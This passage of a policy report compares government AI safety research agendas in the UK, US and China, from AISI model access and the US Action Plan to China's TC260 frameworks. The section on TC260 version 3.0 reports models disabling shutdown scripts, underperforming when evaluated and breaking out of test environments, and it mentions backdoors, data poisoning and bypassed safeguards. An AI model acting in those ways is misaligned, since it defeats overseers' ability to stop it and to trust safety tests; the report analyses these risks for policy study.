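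The most serious weakness is access to models, because AISI has no legal power to make companies share them. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their reviews, and it took 17 days to restore access. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers among the gaps in British policy. AISI itself is not seeking to impose requirements on developers and prefers to work with them on technical standards.

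Losing access would affect some parts of the agenda more than others. Tests before release would stop, but a complexity theorist can study debate without seeing an unreleased model. Irving once thought that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, and now considers that a mistake. He still thinks some work is easiest to do there, such as experiments that need full access to the inner workings of the most capable models. A British law might make a reluctant company grant access, but it would be much less effective if the company's own government had told it to wait.

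## What has the US federal government asked for since 2024?

American officials still want research on how AI models work and how to test them, but since January 2025 they have justified it mainly by national security and international competition, and have set aside earlier requests for research on bias and long-term risk. The White House promised a new national research plan but does not appear to have published one. Most of its AI documents from 2026 concern security tests and company procedures, and contain little guidance for researchers on what to work on.

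### The 2023 research plan

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) is the baseline for judging these changes. The plan, written by people from more than a dozen federal agencies and offices, keeps the eight strategies of the 2019 plan and adds a ninth, on international collaboration. Strategy 4, a two-page section on safety and security, defines safety as limiting any new harm a system might cause, and security as monitoring the integrity of the system itself.

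The paper calls it a fundamental question how much testing is enough before anyone uses a system that nobody can fully explain, or that can respond differently to the same input. Ordinary software is easier to test because engineers can often trace a fault to a particular line and check the repair.

They also wanted tests for "systems-of-systems", in which several AI models and ordinary programs work together. Suppose a hospital uses one model to read scans and another to book treatment. Each might pass its own test, but the booking model might treat a doubtful scan result as certain. Researchers would therefore have to test each part in its setting and then the whole system. They hoped that methods such as formal verification, new programming languages, and ways to combine deep learning with the automatic writing of programs would help.

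The security discussion is mostly about attacks on AI systems. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something false. In model inversion, the attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct its training data. Developers also rely on a small number of software tools, so an attacker who compromised one could reach many AI systems at once. The same passage lists "appropriate metrics for goal alignment" and the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy as open questions.

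One short paragraph covers long-term risks, including specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical target without doing the task, and existential risk from artificial general intelligence. The writers called for more research because these risks are hard to quantify, but they suggested no way to study them.

Strategy 4 clearly names research problems but sets no deadlines or budgets and does not assign the problems to particular agencies. Strategy 3, on ethics, law and society, is longer, at four pages, and includes requests for research on bias, privacy, fairness and the future of work.

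### The US AI Safety Institute in 2024

NIST, the federal standards agency, set up the US AI Safety Institute at President Biden's direction. In May 2024, the Commerce Department released the institute's strategic vision, which started from the principles that AI has to be safe to be beneficial and that safety depends on science. The institute hoped to address problems including a lack of standard metrics for frontier AI and underdeveloped methods of testing it. It planned to test advanced models, write guidelines, and carry out and coordinate technical research.

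This was more a programme for improving measurement than a list of research problems. A year later, the UK institute set out research problems in much more detail, breaking alignment down into questions that a mathematician or a psychologist could work on.

### A new president and a request for a new plan

On taking office in January 2025, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, Biden's main order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. The 2023 research plan did not depend on that order, since it came out five months earlier and Congress requires the government to have one.

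On 23 January, Trump signed an order calling for an AI Action Plan. NITRD's later *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* gave the aims as strengthening "America's AI dominance" and keeping unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hampering private companies.

The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2025), published in April, sought input on rewriting the federal research plan. It asked what the government should prioritise over the next three to five years, especially in areas that industry was unlikely to fund. Its examples included new algorithms, hardware, robots, AI agents, scientific discovery and cyber operations. The topics closest to safety were "research into AI standards, security and reliability" and robustness in changing environments.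 The request did not mention alignment, interpretability or long-term risk.

The list only gave examples, so its omission of those subjects is weak evidence that officials wanted to exclude them. Officials also justified the list with an argument that had barely changed since 2016, that companies underinvest in some important research. This argument applies well to much of safety research, but the officials applied it to national security, infrastructure and science.

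### From safety institute to standards centre

The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, five days after the comment period closed, renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He wanted CAISI to help American companies innovate while keeping their systems secure.

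Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a shift from reducing long-term risks to speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie described the change as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

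CAISI's duties give each of them some support. CAISI stayed inside NIST, and it still signs voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates their models and works on ways to measure AI security. But its evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This phrase favours harms that researchers can already show in a test. Loss of control fits it badly, because clear proof might come only when it is too late to prevent the harm. CAISI also has a new diplomatic duty to oppose foreign regulations that it considers unnecessary burdens on American technology.

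Another duty is to look for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a system misbehave) and other "covert, malicious behavior" in AI systems from adversary countries. The new purpose may matter less here than it seems, because a method that reliably found backdoors in a Chinese model would probably work on an American one too, and alignment researchers want such methods for their own reasons.

The June statement mainly lists testing and security duties. It mentions joint research with industry but does not specify which scientific problems that research should solve.

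### What the Action Plan says about interpretability and control

The White House published its Action Plan, which contains the administration's clearest request for safety research, on 23 July 2025. The text is reproduced as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies. The plan says that experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes AI hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. Its stated goal is "fundamental breakthroughs" in interpretability, control and robustness.

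The plan recommends three actions. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead a technology programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The subject would become a priority in the new national research plan. Several agencies would organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security weaknesses.

The meaning of "control" here is unclear. Many safety researchers use the word to mean guarding against a misaligned model, but "use control" could mean deciding who may operate a system and for what purpose, as a military does with its weapons. The plan also refers to "AI control systems" without defining them, so a funder could justify very different projects under this heading.

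The military rationale could affect which research gets done. A commander might want to know if a system that recognises vehicles will fail in fog, while a researcher worried about loss of control wants to know if a model that has passed every test is hiding something. Interpretability could help answer both questions, but an agency focused only on the commander's question might stop once the system worked in all the expected conditions. Breaking Defense pointed out that unpredictable models are hard to trust even when the stakes are lower.

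The plan's recommendations on evaluation are more practical. NIST would publish guidelines to help agencies test AI for their own purposes, and would work with other science agencies to develop the science of measuring AI. CAISI would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to share findings. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation would pay for places to test AI in secure, realistic conditions. The plan also suggests that regulators could eventually use evaluations to apply existing law to AI.

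Under a separate passage on national security, CAISI would work with developers to evaluate frontier models for risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The stated reason is that American models are the most advanced, so the risks they pose now are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. That is a good argument for testing American models early, whatever one thinks of the race with China.

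Commentators disagreed about how seriously the plan takes interpretability. In a favourable review, Americans for Responsible Innovation placed investment in interpretability, control and robustness "at the heart" of it. AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists interpretability and model behaviour among the gaps that the plan overlooks and that may need more federal involvement. Both descriptions go too far. The subject has its own heading, but it is one of fifteen in the innovation part of the plan, according to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page. The passage includes no budget or deadline.

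### Did a new research plan appear?

Much of the Action Plan's research agenda depends on the promised national research plan. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the White House also intended that plan to prioritise research into new kinds of AI that could replace current methods. The plan therefore had to cover both improving AI's capabilities and making AI easier to understand.

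NITRD posted the public's comments on the research plan in June 2025, but the plan itself does not appear to have been published. The Wilson Center's audit of the Action Plan, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), describes other White House documents on science and security but no new AI research plan. An update was due in May 2026 under the three-year limit Congress set in 2021.

The audit found that by 27 August 2026 the administration had completed a public output for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly implemented 54. Work was in progress on nine, and the auditors could not verify the other 33 from public sources. Their written account does not mention the DARPA programme on interpretability, but the programme may still have started, since some military research is secret.

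The auditors also observed that departments had the best record on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document. On that basis, a new research plan should have been one of the easier ones to complete. A breakthrough in interpretability is much harder to deliver, but a plan could at least have identified which problems it would need to solve.

Without a new plan, agencies have the annual memoranda on research priorities to guide them. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that the memorandum for fiscal year 2027 put AI and quantum computing first, and warned that "American dominance is not guaranteed". Biden's memorandum for 2025 had put "trustworthy" AI first, and Trump's for 2028 concentrates on making research more productive. These documents show that AI matters to the White House, but they don't specify which interpretability problem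 to fund. In July 2026, Kovac reported that the administration had pledged $5 billion for using AI in science.

The national security technology strategy of August 2026 promises an AI strategy, which might eventually fill part of the gap. The Next Web noted that the August document's list of subfields is only illustrative, so the AI strategy could cover new subjects.

Another part of the Action Plan supports outside researchers through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power, data and models. According to the Wilson Center, the resource has supported more than 600 research teams. The Action Plan also encourages open-weight models, partly because academics often need access to a model's parameters for rigorous experiments. These measures make safety research easier but do not specify which questions to study.

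### Security work in 2026

Anthropic's leaders described their new Mythos/Fable system to the White House in March 2026 as an "unstoppable weapon", people who took part in the talks said. Three months later, after Anthropic's partners found ways around the system's safeguards, the administration imposed a temporary export control that limited access for non-US persons. The Wilson Center recounts both events.

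In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The reviews cover cybersecurity, misuse and broader national security concerns.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it directs agencies to protect federal computer systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security. An automatically generated summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* also lists a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and classified benchmarks for AI models.

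Developing a classified benchmark involves research, because its designers must work out which tasks would reveal a dangerous hacking ability. But outside scientists cannot contribute much to a problem they are not allowed to see. The order therefore mainly creates testing and security duties.

The administration wanted to keep these duties light. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump attributed America's lead in AI to its talented industry and his refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives had objected to a longer timeline because it would slow product releases.

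A voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models supports the order, but the administration kept the framework confidential. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish it. They included the progressive Center for American Progress and the free-market Americans for Prosperity.

The groups accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework for national security. But they argued that the public should know the standards and procedures of a process that gives the government early access to powerful models and might let it restrict access for everyone else. A framework that only the largest companies had seen could also disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and members of Congress were trying to write AI rules without knowing how the existing reviews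 worked.

Secrecy also hinders research, because outside researchers cannot check how the reviewers deal with evaluation awareness, for instance, or learn which measurements the reviewers still find unreliable. The government could publish its methods and its main unsolved problems while keeping the test questions secret.

CAISI publishes some of its results. Those listed by the Wilson Center cover DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, which CAISI tested jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute. All three models are Chinese, so the public learns more from this list about how CAISI tests foreign AI than about how it tests American AI. The auditors could not tell from public records whether agencies use the findings when they buy AI or protect critical infrastructure.

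### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as "morally binding" and says federal legislation could follow.

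*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms less kindly as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That summary is a little unfair, since the accord provides for independent audits. But a company that broke a voluntary promise would face embarrassment and perhaps new legislation, not a fine.

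The accord deals with how companies run themselves, not with research problems, but it depends on unfinished research. The *International AI Safety Report* found in February that standardised external audits of frontier companies did not exist, so the auditors may have to start work before a standard is agreed. The 2023 research plan had a passage on developing standards for auditing AI, which would be useful to them now.

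### What Congress has asked for

The requirement to write and update a research plan is still the clearest legal basis for federal AI research priorities. It leaves the choice of problems largely to the executive branch, so different presidents can produce very different plans under the same law.

A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate would support metrics and evaluation tools for AI, along with research and development. The Great American AI Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated the same day as Executive Order 14409, is a discussion draft, not law. The White House's proposal to Congress, summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. It is a legislative programme more than a research agenda, and its other subjects include child protection, data centres and the workforce.

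### New words or new research?

The table compares the 2023 plan with the main documents of the following administration. The judgements in the last column are an interpretation.

| Topic | 2023 plan | Documents of 2025 and 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How to balance it against accuracy | Fundamental breakthroughs | More prominent |
| Attacks on AI systems | Data poisoning, model inversion, compromised tools | Robustness to attack, data poisoning, backdoors | Mostly the same problems |
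| Testing | How much is enough; tests for combined systems | Better measurement; tests for weapons and hacking risks | More focused on national security |
| Formal verification | Mathematical assurances of safety | Absent from the passage on control and robustness | Apparently dropped |
| Alignment | Metrics for goal alignment; specification gaming | "AI control systems", without a definition | Less specific |
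| Existential risk | More research needed | Absent from the research priorities | Apparently dropped |
| Bias and misinformation | Ways to detect and reduce them | Removal of diversity and misinformation from NIST's guidance | Reversed |
| Jobs | Displacement and working conditions | Regular studies of AI's effects on workers | Continued |
| International work | Shared research and standards | Alliances, exports and resistance to Chinese influence | New purpose |

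Some of the changes are only in wording. For example, an executive order issued on the same day as the September accord told agencies to call AI "super intelligence". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order did not change the legal definition of AI. The new term could still confuse readers of federal documents, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for future systems far more capable than humans.

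In the 2023 plan, "security" referred mainly to protecting an AI system from tampering, but in the documents of 2025 and 2026 it often means protecting the United States from what AI can do. The two meanings overlap when an enemy might poison a military system's training data, but not when a chatbot encourages a user's delusions. An agency could therefore fund more "AI security" and still neglect harms unrelated to foreign adversaries or weapons.

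The Action Plan uses "alignment" in a different sense when it tells CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". That is reasonable to test, but it has little to do with whether a model follows its developer's intentions. Counting mentions of alignment in federal documents would therefore give a misleading idea of how much alignment research the government wants.

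The government's requests on bias and misinformation have changed. The Action Plan recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Biometric Update notes that NIST had developed the guide through public comments and workshops. The administration presents the change as protection for free speech, and also wants the government to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". Supporters can fairly argue that political slant is a kind of bias too, but measuring it in a chatbot does not show whether a hiring system rejects qualified applicants because of their race.

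The administration's critics are right that it has changed research priorities as well as vocabulary, though safety research continues. Interpretability has a higher profile than it had under Biden, and the federal government now regularly tests models for dangerous abilities. The topics that have lost attention are mostly social harms and the long-term risks that the 2023 plan mentioned briefly.

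How much this affects researchers depends on what they study. Someone who studies specification gaming could have cited the 2023 plan in a grant application. Under the Action Plan, the same project could probably be presented as robustness work, with an example from defence. A project on racial bias in hiring software would be much harder to relabel.

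## What research directions do Chinese government frameworks set?

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so Chinese officials do not have to choose between "AI safety" and "AI security". The word occurs twice in the full title of the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard for chatbots and similar products. CSET's English translation of the title uses "cybersecurity" in one place and "safety" in the other.

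In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". The newsletter *AI Safety in China* noted that the official English text used "safety", where translations of some earlier documents used "security". The Chinese word was the same as before, but the English wording may reflect how the Party wanted foreigners to read the document.

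The breadth of the word *anquan* affects what counts as research on it. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest edition of the main Chinese framework, lists two very different *anquan* risks: models that refuse to shut down, and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips. Research on deceptive models and research on domestic chip design could therefore both count as work on AI *anquan*.

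"Loss of control" is no more precise. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found that Chinese writing has no established definition of the term for AI. In ordinary use, it can mean that a machine stops working as its rules or owners require, or that people lose the ability to manage it. A factory robot that swings its arm the wrong way fits the first meaning, even if a worker can still unplug it.

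### Who writes which documents

| Body | What it writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Laws | Amended Cybersecurity Law |
| State Council (the central government) | Policy for the whole economy | "AI+" policy of August 2025 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Rules for the internet, data and AI | Rules on generative AI services |
| TC260, a standards committee under the CAC | Technical standards and guidance | AI Safety Governance Frameworks |
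| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research programmes | Guidelines for national key R&D projects |

The division is less clear in practice. For example, the industry ministry, the CAC, the state planning commission and the standards administration jointly issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive* (2024) system of standards for the AI industry.

TC260's frameworks come closest to a Chinese research roadmap for AI safety. The committee has published one every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. Contributors to version 2.0 included leading laboratories and universities as well as Alibaba and Huawei, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). Sheehan and Singer read that version as evidence of how China's AI policy community thinks and as a preview of future standards.

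Companies do not have to follow the frameworks, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators can measure companies against the latest one (CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). That gives companies a reason to pay for research they might otherwise skip.

### How the frameworks pair risks with countermeasures

Version 1.0 (September 2024) divided risks into two groups. *Inherent* risks come from the technology itself, such as a model that nobody can explain or training data corrupted by an attacker. *Application* risks come from how people use it, for instance to commit fraud. Version 2.0 added *derivative* risks, wider effects on society that include lost jobs and weakened ethical norms.

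TC260 then matches risks with technical countermeasures. Few of these are framed as research questions, and many are simply instructions to developers to improve something. *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), SESEC's copy of TC260's own English text, contains one explicit request for research on the transparency and trustworthiness of AI decisions and on ways to correct their errors, drawing on machine learning theory, training methods and human-computer interaction.

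The first row of the table comes from version 1.0 and the others from version 2.0. The right-hand column is an interpretation, because TC260 usually doesn't go further than naming a countermeasure.

| Risk | Countermeasure | Research implied |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can explain a model's output | Keep improving explainability and predictability | Methods that trace a wrong answer to its cause |
| Flaws in an open model spread to products built on it | Assess more carefully how flaws spread | Tests of which flaws survive further training |
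| Models give people knowledge of weapons | Keep sensitive material out of training data | Ways to find such material and check that removing it worked |
| People lose control of an advanced system | Circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations | Stop mechanisms that work when a model resists them |

Version 2.0 went furthest beyond 1.0 on open models, weapons and loss of control. Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models, which the government had generally supported. TC260 warned that criminals could use these models to train malicious ones more easily. Its proposed countermeasure, assessing how flaws spread, would not stop someone from deliberately retraining a sound model.

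Version 1.0 had already mentioned that AI might one day try to seize control from people. Version 2.0 put human control first in a new list of principles for trustworthy AI and called for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. China Daily (2025) quoted Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who described a "major leap" from preventing risks in general to ensuring that people stay in control.

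TC260 also introduced a scheme for grading risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. This could eventually help set research priorities, because the same mistake would get different grades in a film recommender and in a hospital. For now the scheme is general, and regulators of each industry are supposed to adapt it. Sheehan and Singer find it "a bit bureaucratic".

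### A worked example: weapons knowledge

Version 2.0 warns of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here the phrase refers to dangerous knowledge spreading, not an AI system escaping human control, so counting mentions of "loss of control" in Chinese documents would give a misleading total. The spread of this knowledge is an application risk because the harm depends on what somebody does with the model.

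TC260's countermeasure is to exclude sensitive data in these fields from training, which raises unsolved problems. It is hard to decide which data is sensitive, because a paper about making a vaccine may describe steps that also help to grow a dangerous virus. A filter strict enough to stop a skilled attacker might also make the model useless to medical researchers. Developers would need to test filters of varying strictness and measure how much the model still helps each group.

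The developer would also have to show that the knowledge is gone. Searching the training data isn't enough, because a model might work out a missing step from ordinary chemistry. Researchers would have to test what the model can help people do. For an open-weight model, they would have to repeat the tests after further training, which may restore the knowledge.

TC260 says that terrorists could obtain weapons knowledge through "retrieval-augmented generation", in which a system looks up documents while it is answering. The framework identifies the threat well, but even perfect filtering of the training data, its stated countermeasure, would not affect what the system can look up later. Addressing this route requires different research, for example on how to recognise dangerous requests and control access to particular sources.

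### What version 3.0 added

By September 2026, several of these dangers had become real. TC260's third version has separate categories for AI agents and for "embodied" AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. The 48-page Chinese text includes a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents.

TC260 distinguishes agent risks in identity and permissions, planning, tool use, and memory. An attacker might steal an agent's login, change its goal, corrupt a tool it relies on, or plant false information in its memory that affects a decision weeks later. Each of these risks needs its own test, and a model that refuses every harmful chat request could still fail all four.

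Version 3.0 also describes model behaviour that involved no attacker. Citing industry reports, TC260 says that some models disabled or rewrote a shutdown script to continue a task, some deliberately did worse when they detected that they were being evaluated, and some broke out of a test environment into outside systems to improve their scores. The committee concludes that such behaviour challenges both people's ability to control and interrupt AI and the validity of safety tests.

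These reports undermine "one-click control", one of the previous year's countermeasures. It protects people only if the system cannot interfere with the button, and a model that edits its own shutdown script can do so. This makes the research problem harder, because engineers have to put the stop mechanism out of the model's reach and then test it on a model that resists shutdown.

Evaluation awareness is also on the Singapore list, so Chinese officials and the international group have identified some of the same problems. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because both relied on incidents that AI developers and testers had reported. Chinese institutes have since begun to produce their own evidence. According to Legal Daily's *AI越界警示* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, ran replication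 tests in which some frontier models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems.

The article, which first appeared in a newspaper of the state news agency Xinhua, notes that some evaluations ran with the protections found in public products switched off, and that the incidents do not prove AI is generally out of control or has a will of its own. It still argues for acting before the risk spreads widely.

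TC260 now compares the weaknesses of open and closed models. Users can remove or bypass an open model's protections, and nobody can repair every copy at once. A closed model's developer designs the protections alone, and outsiders find them hard to audit. The comparison is convenient for China, whose companies publish many of the leading open models, but it is also fair. It points to research on tamper-resistant protections for open models and secure outside access to closed ones.

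The preface goes further than the listed risks, saying that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to predict and control it. TC260 also wants work on widely accepted norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, but doesn't say who should do this work or what the norms should cover.

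Wang Zhiwei, who works at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of models' guardrails (CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)). A university or testing company could start work on these tests immediately, but none of them would detect a model that recognises that it is being tested.

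### What laws and national plans say about research

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, asks all countries to invest more in research and development and to make AI more interpretable, transparent and safe. It also calls for systems to test AI and for countries to share information about threats. The plan is a diplomatic proposal, so it has no budget and does not break interpretability down into specific research questions.

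The amended Cybersecurity Law has more authority but less detail. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime to Address AI*. A new article commits the state to support research on basic AI theory and key technologies such as algorithms, and to build up training data and computing power. It also calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and supervision. The article ties research support to improving AI and treats safety mainly as something for officials to oversee. A scientist could argue that interpretability counts as basic theory, but the law does not require funders to accept that argument.

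National economic plans have a similar balance. The State Council's "AI+" policy, which aims to spread AI through the economy and public services, targets more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the safety framework contain no comparable target for research. The Party's October 2025 recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan included applying AI in every industry and improving laws, application standards and ethical guidelines.

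In its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, CAICT writes of putting a "safety core" inside the "flywheel" of development, and says that industry can grow well only if the two are joined. It also admits that defences are still at an exploratory stage and that safety testing is getting harder. The flywheel metaphor appeals to ministries responsible for growth, but it gives little guidance for cases where safety work would delay a product.

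### How the directions reach laboratories

Frameworks do not award grants, so their priorities have to reach researchers in other ways. The most direct is through the Ministry of Science and Technology's guidelines for national key R&D projects, which list the topics on which teams can apply and the results they have to deliver. If a guideline required a tool that detects backdoors with a certain accuracy, a concern stated vaguely in a framework would become a contractual requirement for the funded team.

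The National Natural Science Foundation of China funds research that is more basic. In 2021 it began a major research plan on "explainable and generalisable" methods for the next generation of AI. TC260 asked for research on explainability three years later, so its framework endorsed a direction that Chinese scientists were already following. Safety and capability are closely tied in the plan, since a method that generalises better is useful whether or not it is safer.

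Some research on AI risk is funded under other headings. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, uses a "Chernobyl accident" in AI as a planning metaphor and recommends safety thresholds, worst-case preparation, and backup systems that tolerate failure. The paper credits a National Social Science Fund project on China's national security law, which a search for "artificial intelligence" in grant titles would miss.

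Technical standards are probably the quickest way to put the framework into practice. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework came out, TC260 drafted a map of the standards needed to carry it out, and standards for labelling AI-generated content followed within the year. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

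Writing a standard creates research work, because somebody has to find out what a good test is before a committee can require it. The organisations that do this research are often the ones the standard will apply to. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and two of the largest state banks helped write TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to using AI safely, along with government testing centres. The companies know where systems fail in practice, but they also have an interest in tests that their own products can pass.

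University researchers work on similar problems. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, divided the risks of language models into inherent and application risks, as TC260 does. They recorded real incidents on standard "risk label cards", which AI and human experts filled in together. They graded each risk as high, medium or low with an adapted version of DREAD, a computer security method that scores threats on factors such as how much damage an attack would do and how easily someone could repeat it. This is close to the grading TC260 wants, but the shared vocabulary is not evidence of who influenced whom.

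### China's counterpart to a safety institute

China has no single body like Britain's AI Security Institute. In February 2025, during the Paris summit, several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), CnAISDA appeared to be the government's equivalent of a safety institute, and it gave China a way to join international discussions after the international network of safety institutes initially left the country out.

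The organisation's Chinese name uses "research network" where the English name uses "association", and puts "development" before "safety". The theme of its first official event, on 11 February, was progress in AI technology and its application, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). That institute, part of Tsinghua University, organised the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Researchers from Tsinghua and Qi Zhi also sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus.

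CnAISDA is more accurately described as a network. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* identified several government-linked Chinese organisations that did work like that of the British and American institutes, and most of CnAISDA's member institutions are among them. The association can therefore draw on serious technical expertise, but the experts work for its members, which have their own priorities. It can ask a member to study shutdown resistance, for example, but it cannot reassign a team to the work as the British institute can.

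The domestic influence of China's AI safety institute is uncertain. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its creation a pivotal moment for governing frontier AI in China but say it faces substantial domestic challenges. Their *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), published four months later, still describes obstacles to turning the institute's ambition into influence.

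CnAISDA may also lose its international role. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new world AI body would displace it. Version 3.0 fits that prediction, since its principle on international cooperation names the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, but not CnAISDA. If the prediction is right, foreign safety institutes that want to compare test results with other scientists could have to deal with a diplomatic organisation instead.

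### Is frontier risk now a research priority?

The case for yes has grown stronger each year. TC260 gave a brief warning in 2024, covered stop mechanisms in 2025, and in 2026 described models resisting them in detail. A state institute has also tested for such behaviour. Concordia AI (2025) reported that one of China's seven most senior officials had warned at Davos about unrestrained competition in AI, and that 17 Chinese companies had endorsed a set of safety commitments.

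But the rules companies must obey developed from other concerns. Sheehan and Singer identify control of politically sensitive content as the main force behind China's binding AI regulations, and don't expect that to change. The national standard for generative AI starts its list of risks with content that violates "core socialist values". A company with a limited budget for safety research will naturally begin with what a regulator checks, which is more likely to be a model's political answers than its tendency to hide abilities.

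Some of the resulting research is useful for both censorship and safety. A filter that removes banned political material from training data uses much the same engineering as one that removes instructions for making a nerve agent, and a reliable way to stop users from bypassing a model's restrictions works for both kinds of material. The overlap ends with models that act on their own, because censors care about what a model will say to the public, which reveals little about what an agent will do with access to a company's servers.

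Safety also competes with economic growth for priority. Version 3.0 names the promotion of AI innovation and development as the "first priority" in the same sentence that calls for norms on catastrophic risk. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to opportunities than to risks in both words and actions, and that its evaluations of frontier risks lagged behind US ones. In its introduction to the generative AI standard, CSET questions whether regulators can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

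The frameworks matter for domestic policy as well as diplomacy. TC260 publishes English translations, but it launches each version at a domestic cybersecurity event, and the earlier versions led to domestic standards. Frontier risk has probably become a legitimate subject for Chinese state researchers without displacing content control or growth. A binding standard that made developers test whether their models resist shutdown or hide their abilities would be much stronger evidence that frontier risk is a priority than another framework would. TC260 moved quickly after version 1.0, so a draft standard could appear within months if the CAC wanted one.

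## What do the EU, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India prioritise?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading AI models. The EU, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India have AI companies too, but much of their safety work concerns models that others built. All except the EU mostly prioritise what AI does in ordinary use, such as in an office, a court or a local language.

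| | Main document | Body behind it | Distinctive research priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
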